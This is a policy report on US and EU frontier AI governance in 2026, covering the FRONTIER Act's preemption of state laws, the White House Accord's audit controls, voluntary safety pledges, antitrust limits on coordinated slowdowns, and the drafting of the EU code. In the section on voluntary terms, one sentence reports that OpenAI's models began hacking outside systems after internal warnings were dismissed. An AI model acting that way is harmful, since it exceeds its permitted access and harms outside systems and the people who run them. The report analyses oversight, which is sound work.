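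All six sponsors had accepted a single national standard in July. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Trahan praised the bill for giving developers "a single, clear national standard to build on". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called it imperfect but wanted something "that can actually pass this Congress and get signed into law". Some supporters of regulation also backed the bill. In an endorsement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, who now directs US policy at a research institute that favours mandatory audits, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date and cited its narrower preemption as one reason. At least part of the safety movement therefore accepted the July trade, though ARI still opposed the preemption clause.

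The sponsors had no matching commitment from the Senate, where Cruz and Cantwell, of the Commerce Committee, were holding separate talks. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called their bill the most likely route to action that year. But on September 9 Cantwell posted her concerns on X, and the two sides disagreed over how far the bill should go. Objecting in public makes it harder for a senator to back down later, which can get her better terms or end the talks. The talks had produced no federal AI safety statute by the time of the election.

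### What the election changed

In the Republican Congress, Democrats who turned down a trade had to worry that the majority would preempt state laws and give them nothing in return, as it had tried to do in 2025. That threat mostly disappears in January, when Democratic leaders will begin deciding which bills reach the floor in both chambers. If they do nothing, the state laws stay in force.

The companies' alternative to a deal got worse at the same time. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They also gained attorney general offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio. If Congress does nothing, the industry can expect more state laws and more officials willing to enforce them. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat elected caucus chair on November 18, has asked companies whether they would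 rather have rules from Washington or from 50 state governments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The companies still have help from the executive branch. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comment on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. Colorado had already replaced that law with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may not have caused the change, but other states could reasonably see it as a warning. A company that expects similar pressure to work in other states has less need for a deal with Congress.

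Democrats also need Trump if they want federal duties. If everyone voted, with 259 House seats they would be 31 votes short of overriding a veto, and with 56 Senate seats they would be 11 short. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. But he wrote in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and preemption is the one thing Democrats can offer that he has publicly asked for. The election made them less willing to offer it.

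It is also unclear who would bargain for the Democrats. Jeffries would not rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one because it would take subjects away from their committees. In the Senate, Schumer beat a challenger who backed a joint committee on AI, and had not said whether he supported one. Lieu was drafting a rival bill on testing, audits and disclosure. He had said in December 2025 that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress set a "reasonable standard", but by the following November he was rejecting any bill that would stop states from going beyond the federal standard, as Broadband Breakfast reports.

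### Ceiling or floor

A federal ceiling stops states from requiring more of developers than federal law does, while a floor lets them require more. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would create a ceiling on certain subjects, and the changes in Trahan's November 19 summary would make it a floor. Trahan has not published bill text, so the right-hand column of the table relies on press accounts of her summary.

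| Part of section 9 | As introduced in July | Trahan's November summary |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Subjects covered | Disclosure and outside audits about catastrophic risk; incident reporting | No reported change |
| (b) Main rule | States may not "adopt or enforce" rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in these subjects | More protective state laws survive; weaker ones give way |
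| (c) Exceptions | General laws that do not target AI developers; rules for people and firms that use AI; protections for minors; states' own purchases | No reported change |
| (d) Who is a developer | Anyone who builds, trains or owns a model, except a firm that only deploys it | No reported change |
| Expiry date | None | None reported |

Suppose a state requires every frontier developer to undergo an audit twice a year by an auditor the state chooses. The July bill requires an annual audit, by an auditor the developer chooses, only for developers above its financial thresholds, which include $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Under 9(b), the state law would be preempted because outside auditing is a covered subject. A developer that had trained a frontier model but spent only $800 million would then face no mandatory audit, because it would fall below the federal threshold. Under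 Trahan's floor, the state law would survive, and the largest developers would have to meet both audit requirements.

A different state law would be much harder to classify if it let the state choose the auditor and covered smaller developers, but required an audit only every two years. It would be stricter than the federal bill in two ways and weaker in a third. A judge could compare the laws as a whole or provision by provision. Comparing them by provision would probably keep the state's choice of auditor and replace its timetable with the federal one. New York's incident rule raises the same problem, because its 72-hour deadline matches the July bill's but it covers fewer kinds of incident. It is unclear from the public accounts of Trahan's summary who would decide such questions, and a company that disliked a state law would have good reason to raise them in court.

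The July text is ambiguous too, because of the word "new". It might refer only to duties that states create after the federal law passes, which would leave California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act unaffected, or it might cover any duty that federal law does not already impose. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan said in July that the clause was aimed at closely related state laws and named those two, along with Illinois's SB 315. The text bans enforcing state rules as well as adopting them, which also suggests the broader reading. Trahan's floor would make the question less important, because the stricter parts of existing laws would survive under either reading.

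Even the ceiling has gaps that would help supporters of state regulation. Because 9(b) covers only disclosure, audits and reporting, it would not displace state whistleblower protections. A ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models also falls outside those subjects, so under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a state might be able to forbid a release but not require an audit before it. A company would probably argue that such a ban conflicts with the federal scheme as a whole, and courts can strike down state laws for conflicts that Congress did not list.

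State attorneys general would also keep a role under the July bill. They could opt in to receive federal audit and incident reports and sue developers for breaking the federal duties, although a lawsuit by the US attorney general would put theirs on hold. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the bill would give state officials something in return for the powers they lose.

The floor's main weakness as a bargain is that it gives companies very little. They would take on federal duties everywhere and still have to follow the strictest rules in each state. Schruers told the December 1 panel that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". A floor would mostly not provide one, although a federal minimum might persuade some states not to write their own laws. His argument that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most is weaker here, because the audits would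 apply to companies that spend at least $1 billion.

On the same panel, Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC suggested that Congress could match the strongest protections states have already passed and let courts resolve only direct conflicts between state and federal law. States would then have less reason to add rules, and companies might get something close to one standard without an explicit ban on state laws. But companies would have to accept the strictest state's terms nationally, and any state could end the uniformity by passing another law.

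### The last weeks of the old Congress

In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote on a combined AI bill in December. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that on November 24 he and other House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's legislation before the new Congress begins. The bill it describes funds a federal AI standards centre at $100 million a year, which matches the June package more closely than it matches the FRONTIER Act alone.

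Obernolte had not accepted Trahan's floor as of the December 1 report. He has a clear reason to refuse, since he presented the July bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules and the floor would allow one. But his position weakens after January 3, when Trahan's party will control the committees and she will need his name less. He could still ask for changes in return for any Republican votes he can bring, but his agreement would not secure Trump's signature.

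On the December 1 panel, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Schruers expected some movement but doubted it would be comprehensive. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says bipartisan interest creates openings for legislation, but divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

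Lieu wanted the old Congress to pass a different bill before it ended, the AI Kill Switch Act, which he introduced with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful AI systems slowed or shut down. In late November it was still in committee.

The annual defence bill is the more likely route for AI provisions in December, because Congress passes one every year and members attach unrelated measures to it. The AI terms that Lau and colleagues describe for this year's bill concern chip exports, not state laws. One would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Johnson and Jeffries have both said they support adding chip restrictions. Unlike Obernolte and Trahan, they together lead nearly every member of the House. Trump, whose administration approved some chip sales to Chinese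 buyers, would still have to sign the bill.

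## Can a company's signature bind it, or anyone else?

No federal statute requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, but six companies have promised to do so. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump now wants federal agencies to use for AI.) Trump published the accord on Truth Social as one page of text and one page of signatures.

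### The White House Accord

The signers agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Each company would run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and stop the models from hacking other systems. An internal team would check that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator would do so independently. An independent committee of the board would receive all the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

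*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and two Palantir executives came to the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir had all signed voluntary AI commitments at the Biden White House in 2023, so they don't refuse such pledges on principle.

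The Accord has no deadlines or penalties and does not require companies to publish their audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also sets no common auditor or testing method. The outside auditor only has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides how they are meant to operate. A developer with weak controls that work as designed would pass, just as it could pass the annual audit in the July FRONTIER Act. The Accord has no equivalent of that bill's second check, in which a licensed verifier judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

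Some deadlines came later, on December 3, when members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and the White House announced what they had agreed to. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have a board committee review its compliance. The White House announced no penalty for missing a date.

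The signers disagree about what the Accord is for. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allows both readings because it leaves open whether Congress should eventually make the measures law.

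### Who can commit a company

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which leaves open whom it binds. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, the board of directors manages a company or oversees the people who do. The chief executive has whatever powers the board and the bylaws give her. These normally cover everyday business, such as hiring an auditor. Outsiders can usually rely on her apparent authority for such business, but much less for something extraordinary, such as selling the company. A promise to stop training models for a year is probably closer to selling the company than to hiring an auditor.

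The Accord's fourth layer requires a committee of directors, which a chief executive can't create without the board. Pichai could promise to ask the directors of Google's parent company for one, but they could refuse and even dismiss him. Zuckerberg's signature makes a committee more likely, because he controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta and could replace directors who defied him. Brockman is not OpenAI's chief executive, but OpenAI sent representatives to the December meeting, so it could hardly claim that he had signed without permission.

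Anthropic and OpenAI also have unusual bodies above or beside the board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the directors. The Trust does not approve individual contracts or product releases, and a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the business, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own rules would allow it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured these terms in October 2025, before they let OpenAI restructure. The committee can therefore block a release that an OpenAI executive has promised for a certain date. Its power is also harder to abolish than an ordinary company policy, because both attorneys general would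 have reason to object.

Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Only shareholders with a substantial holding can sue to enforce that duty, so a member of the public who thinks Anthropic has broken a safety promise cannot sue on that basis, even if the board clearly approved the promise.

### Contract, pledge or policy

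How firmly a promise binds a company depends mostly on its form. Suppose a developer signs a two-year contract that gives an evaluation firm the same access to its models as its own staff. If the developer cuts off access after six months, the firm can sue. But the firm may also agree to drop the matter, perhaps in return for a different contract, and nobody else can object, so even a binding contract protects the public only as long as the firm wants to enforce it.

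A public pledge usually gives nobody a contract claim, but consumer-protection law may still apply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against statements that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking several privacy promises. The company settled without a fine by accepting an order that exposed it to penalties for later violations, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order.

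Vague pledges are hard to prove false. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders over their chief executive's breach of the company's published ethics code, because it regarded the code as aspirational. A promise of "robust" controls has the same weakness, but a promise to hire an auditor by December 31 is much easier to prove false. The December dates therefore made the Accord slightly more enforceable.

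But the commission may be reluctant to enforce the law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, among the leaders of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group that coordinates federal AI policy. Ferguson would have to accuse companies of deceiving the public about an accord that Trump signed. State attorneys general enforce similar laws and do not answer to Trump.

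The third form is a policy that the company writes and can rewrite itself. California's SB 53 has given some of these policies legal force since January 2026. A large developer must comply with its published risk framework, and if it materially changes the framework, it must publish its reasons within 30 days. The developer can therefore be fined for breaking its framework, but generally not for weakening it first and complying with the new version.

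| Form of promise | Who can enforce it | How the company can get out |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with an outside evaluator | The evaluator | Get the evaluator's consent, use a termination clause or pay damages |
| Public pledge, such as the Accord | The Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general, if the pledge was misleading | Announce a change of plan |
| Company safety policy | The board and, for a framework covered by SB 53, California's attorney general | Adopt a new version |

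### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

A company can rewrite its own promise, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on a published roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports.

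The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the world might become less safe. It also said it could not meet some of the policy's hardest requirements alone, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing quickly.

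Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told Time that he understood the change but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Another problem is that Version 3.0 removes the promise to pause when rivals are close behind. The pledge was most valuable then, because that is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

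Anthropic's argument about rivals is plausible, but the company also had rivals in 2023 and could have made the same argument then. It had never announced a pause under the old rule, so nobody knows whether it would have kept the pledge if that had required a large sacrifice. It ended the pledge by revising the rule, without breaking it. OpenAI had given itself a similar way out in April 2025, when it revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

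The change is also hard to reconcile with a promise Anthropic made to others. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it signed around the Seoul summit of May 2024, companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. The text has no exception for a company whose rivals are catching up. Anthropic could reply that each signer chooses its own thresholds, and no court or regulator is responsible for judging that reply.

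### What rivals can agree to

Seven months after Anthropic dropped the pause pledge, its chief executive called on developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that developers coordinate on safety standards and pace, and that governments then cooperate internationally. He committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

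Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day, September 12, that OpenAI would "do the same" about evaluators, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Altman made one specific promise for OpenAI, but Musk made none for xAI, which would be free to keep evaluators out and train as fast as it liked.

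Amodei could commit Anthropic to evaluators without other companies because the promise is useful even if nobody copies it. The value of a promise to slow down depends more on what competitors do. Suppose each of two laboratories would lose $3 billion by pausing alone for six months, mostly because customers would move to the other, but only $500 million if both paused. Each values the added safety from a joint pause at $1 billion and thinks a pause by one company would achieve almost nothing. Neither will pause alone, although each would be $500 million better off if both paused.

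Each laboratory would do better still by secretly training while the other paused. They would therefore need an agreement and a way to check it, which is one reason to put evaluators inside the companies first. But American antitrust law may forbid the agreement. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised this problem in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated and verified pause.

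The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Safety is a weak defence for an agreement meant to reduce competition. A national society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable.

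The suspicion that companies will use joint safety work to slow each other down also has a precedent. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a shared research programme on pollution controls to delay the controls. The carmakers settled without admitting it.

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of their subscriptions. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the complaint says competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This closely follows the reasoning of the engineers' case.

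The plaintiffs will need to prove that there was an agreement, because companies do not break the Sherman Act merely by acting alike. Their main evidence is the exchange of September 12, in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also publicly agreed with Amodei. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite a July statement, signed by senior staff at several laboratories, about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The public posts praised an essay but gave no date or amount by which anyone would slow down, so they are fairly weak evidence of a deal and nearly useless as commitments.

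Even these plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself, and they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Courts have long protected joint lobbying, even by competitors who would profit from the law they want. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could therefore campaign together for a law that slowed them all down, although a private agreement to slow down by the same amount might be illegal.

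Competitors can also share some technical information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a statement that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes the statement as a useful model for sharing threats and vulnerabilities in AI, but notes that the statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development, their models' capabilities or release dates. It advises companies to define any joint project narrowly and keep making their own business decisions.

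Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Altman as saying OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. His top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. The two companies may not disagree much about the law. Lehane was defending talks that had been going on for several weeks, while Amodei also wanted to coordinate on pace, which carries more legal risk.

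Ferguson was hostile to an antitrust exemption. He said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" if companies ask for regulation and an exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He suspected that they wanted protection from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, made the same complaint. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming and offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern.

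*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on October 7 that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts whether such cooperation needed special protection.

Under the Accord the signers will also meet regularly to set safety standards, and Crowell & Moring think these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Trump's signature does not remove those concerns. In 1940 oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to prop up petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity because Congress had not authorised the scheme. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to sue over a particular project,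 but private plaintiffs could still sue. A dependable exemption would have to come from Congress, where the companies would again need 60 senators.

### Do companies keep their pledges?

The Accord is at least the third set of pledges that American frontier developers have made since 2023. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had made eight commitments, among them outside testing before release and protection of model weights. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* called the pledges a critical step towards responsible AI and said that the administration would also pursue bipartisan legislation.

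In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies by breaking each commitment into specific criteria and searching for public evidence that a company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over 50 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

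The study measures what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guards its weights well but keeps the details secret, perhaps for good security reasons, would score zero. A high score also doesn't prove that the pledge changed anything, since OpenAI might have tested its models anyway. But if a company discloses nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it kept its promise.

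The Seoul commitments included a promise that was easier to check. Sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris AI summit of February 2025, and four more joined later. By METR's count, 12 companies had published one by the end of that year. Some were late. xAI released a draft in time for the summit, promised a final version within three months, and published it in August.

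In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded those 12 documents against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a framework combining the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Most companies did not say how much risk they would tolerate or what capability would make them pause development. The researchers chose stricter criteria than the companies had agreed to in Seoul, so a low score is stronger evidence of a weak document than of a broken promise.

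The Seoul commitments are worded loosely enough for a signer and its critics to disagree about whether it has kept them. Google released a version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a safety report on it about three weeks later. Sixty British members of parliament accused Google of violating the commitments, and Google said it was honouring them. The signers had promised transparency about their safety measures, but they had set no deadline relative to a model's release and named nobody to settle disputes.

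### Is a voluntary term worth having?

Voluntary terms can take effect sooner than legislation. If the signers meet their December deadline, they will have outside auditors three months after the Accord. The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, would not require large developers to undergo their first annual audit until at least a year after enactment. A company can also test a practice before legislators know enough to require it. The published risk frameworks began as company policies, and California and New York later required them.

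Competition can also spread good practices. As quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi responds that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that its standards remain far too low. Recruits can reward only the practices they can see, which probably favours published frameworks over good security.

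Voluntary terms are weakest when keeping them would hurt a company's business. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge because of competition, although it had been among the developers most willing to restrain themselves. Voluntary terms also don't bind companies that don't sign them. An internal control works only if someone acts on it. Basu writes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The Accord's board committee might have caught this if the warnings had reached it and the directors had been willing to overrule the executives.

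Amodei does not treat pledges as a substitute for law. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and then described what Anthropic had done voluntarily towards them. Supporters of a statute face the danger that a senator might accept the Accord as a reason to drop the audit requirement from a federal bill. Companies could then keep any preemption they had won in the same bill for as long as the law lasted, while their promise to hire auditors would last only as long as six boards found it worthwhile.

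## Who speaks for those not in the room?

The executives who signed the White House Accord spoke for companies they help run. Small developers, businesses that build on other people's models, and the public mostly take part in talks on frontier AI rules through proxies, who differ a great deal in what they can promise.

### Messengers, representatives and delegates

A 12-person AI company in Lisbon that can't spare anyone for meetings in Brussels could pay a consultant to read out its letter. The consultant would be a messenger, who may not change the message. The company could also join a trade association, whose staff are representatives with discretion. They can offer a compromise the company has never seen, but they can't commit the company to it. Or the company could give a lawyer power of attorney to sign on its behalf, which would make the lawyer a delegate who can commit it.

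| Proxy | Who chose it | Who can dismiss it | What its "yes" does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant (messenger) | The company | The company | Passes on the company's own answer |
| Association staff (representatives) | The association's board | The board; a single member can only leave | Signals support without binding any member |
| Lawyer with a power of attorney (delegate) | The company | The company, which should also tell the other side | Binds the company |

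These questions get harder when nobody hired the proxy. If a group campaigns for the public on AI safety, its board and donors can replace its director, but the public cannot. The political theorist Laura Montanaro argues in *The Democratic Legitimacy of Self-Appointed Representatives* (2012) that such a group can still be legitimate if the people it claims to speak for have some way to authorise it or hold it to account, even after it has acted. That test is hard to meet for a group that claims to represent everyone a dangerous model might hurt.

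### Who wrote the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI involved more proxies than any other text on frontier models. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" such a code (European Commission, 2024). The code had to cover at least the Act's duties for general-purpose models, including the extra ones for models with systemic risk, and was due by May 2, 2025. If no adequate code was ready by August 2, the Commission could write common rules itself. Developers who stalled therefore risked getting rules they had no part in drafting.

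The Act treated model providers and civil society organisations differently. Under Recital 116, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, the AI Office could invite every model provider to take part, and could consult civil society organisations "where appropriate".

In practice, the process for drafting the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was open to almost anyone with a plausible interest. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting in September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The Commission later counted more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, advocacy groups, copyright holders and national governments.

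Thirteen experts wrote the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and they included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The draft lists independence, including the absence of financial interests, among the selection criteria. It also reports 427 written comments in an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

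Nobody voted on the drafts. The chairs could keep a sentence that 300 participants disliked, or rewrite one because a single comment had persuaded them. They were representatives with very wide discretion, since participants had not chosen them and could not dismiss them, but the chairs' agreement did not bind any company or government.

The schedule was hard on small organisations. The chairs published their first draft on November 14, and the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* set a deadline of November 28 for comments. The second draft came out six days before Christmas, with comments due on January 15. In that draft's opening statement, the chairs acknowledged that they had had little time between receiving feedback and publishing, and had mainly added clarifications and detail. A large developer could assign a team to respond, but a charity with two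 policy staff would have struggled to keep up.

### Access and over-reach

Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission announced that these would follow the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it, and that all participants would get high-level minutes. According to the Commission, people could speak, question the chairs and answer their polls in the working groups, which were open to the other participants.

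In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both track corporate lobbying, complained that big developers had used privileged access to weaken the code. Nobody disputes that the workshops took place, but their effect is harder to establish, because the chairs also received hundreds of written comments and a change between two drafts doesn't show who asked for it.

*The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) reports that some of the drafters described their work as the first attempt to turn legal rules into detailed guidelines for developing AI models. Nobody could do that well without talking to engineers at the companies that build them. Companies may also speak more freely about their models when critics are absent. But critics then can't challenge the companies' claims, and minutes that name nobody make those claims hard to check later.

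Companies, by contrast, complained that the code went beyond the Act. In early 2025, Google objected to the outside testing in the drafts. The European Commission replied that the code "does not impose obligations" and only helps providers meet those they already have.

That reply is legally correct but a little too simple. A company that doesn't follow the code has to convince the AI Office in some other way, so the code influences what the office will expect. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse, while the code demands extensive measures against it. The paper also argues that leaving so much to the providers' discretion could dilute the rules. Two of its three authors work with The Future Society, a think tank that publicly commented on the code, so they are not disinterested either.

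### Two safety terms across the drafts

The list of systemic risks and the duty to get an outside evaluation changed in opposite directions.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named systemic risks | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | The same four |
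| Other risks | Developers may consider more | Developers may consider a further list, which includes risks to fundamental rights | Developers must work through set categories, such as public health and fundamental rights, and identify any further systemic risks |
| Outside evaluation before release | Where appropriate | Required, with exceptions | Required, with exceptions |

The named risks fell from six to four. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission in March 2025 that narrowing the law through a code was "dangerous" and "undemocratic". Carme Artigas, who had spoken for the Council Presidency in the 2023 talks, joined them. Their objection was partly about authority. Parliament and the Council had adopted a text that mentions risks to fundamental rights, and 13 experts whom neither had appointed seemed to be conceding part of it.

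The Act gave the chairs some legal justification for narrowing the list, because it defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and small, old models can discriminate too. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) criticise that definition in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They see no clear reason why large-scale discrimination or manipulation should count as systemic only when it comes from a frontier model. If they are right, the legislators share the blame for the narrower list. The final code restored some of what the third draft had made optional. A developer must now look for risks to fundamental rights, though it may conclude that its model poses none on a systemic scale.

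Outside evaluation became a firmer commitment, although the companies had a fairly good argument against it. The Act requires developers to evaluate and attack their own models, and mentions independent external testing only in an explanatory paragraph, "as appropriate". Under the final code, developers commit to using qualified outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or they have searched and found nobody suitable. If few qualified evaluators exist, a developer could rely on the second exception for years, and the developer makes the first judgment about who is qualified.

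Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said that model providers had "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The list of risks is better evidence for his claim than the evaluation duty is.

### Approval by the Commission and the AI Board

On August 1, 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, which has one representative per member state, published assessments finding the code adequate. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* notes that the two bodies assessed it separately. Parliament had no vote, but its members followed the drafting through a working group.

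The Commission could also have given the code "general validity" across the EU, though national experts could have stopped this by a qualified majority. The final text of the 2026 amendment to the Act, hosted by the Council of the EU, removes that option and has the Commission alone assess whether a code covers the Act's duties, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion. National governments therefore now advise on the assessment instead of sharing in it. This may affect the next revision of the code, which the AI Office has promised to review at least every two years.

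### Who signed, and what signing did

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 signatories to the EU's AI code on the first day. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but not the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Some very small companies were no longer listed, such as Accexible, which was still there in April. They may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have decided that they don't make general-purpose models.

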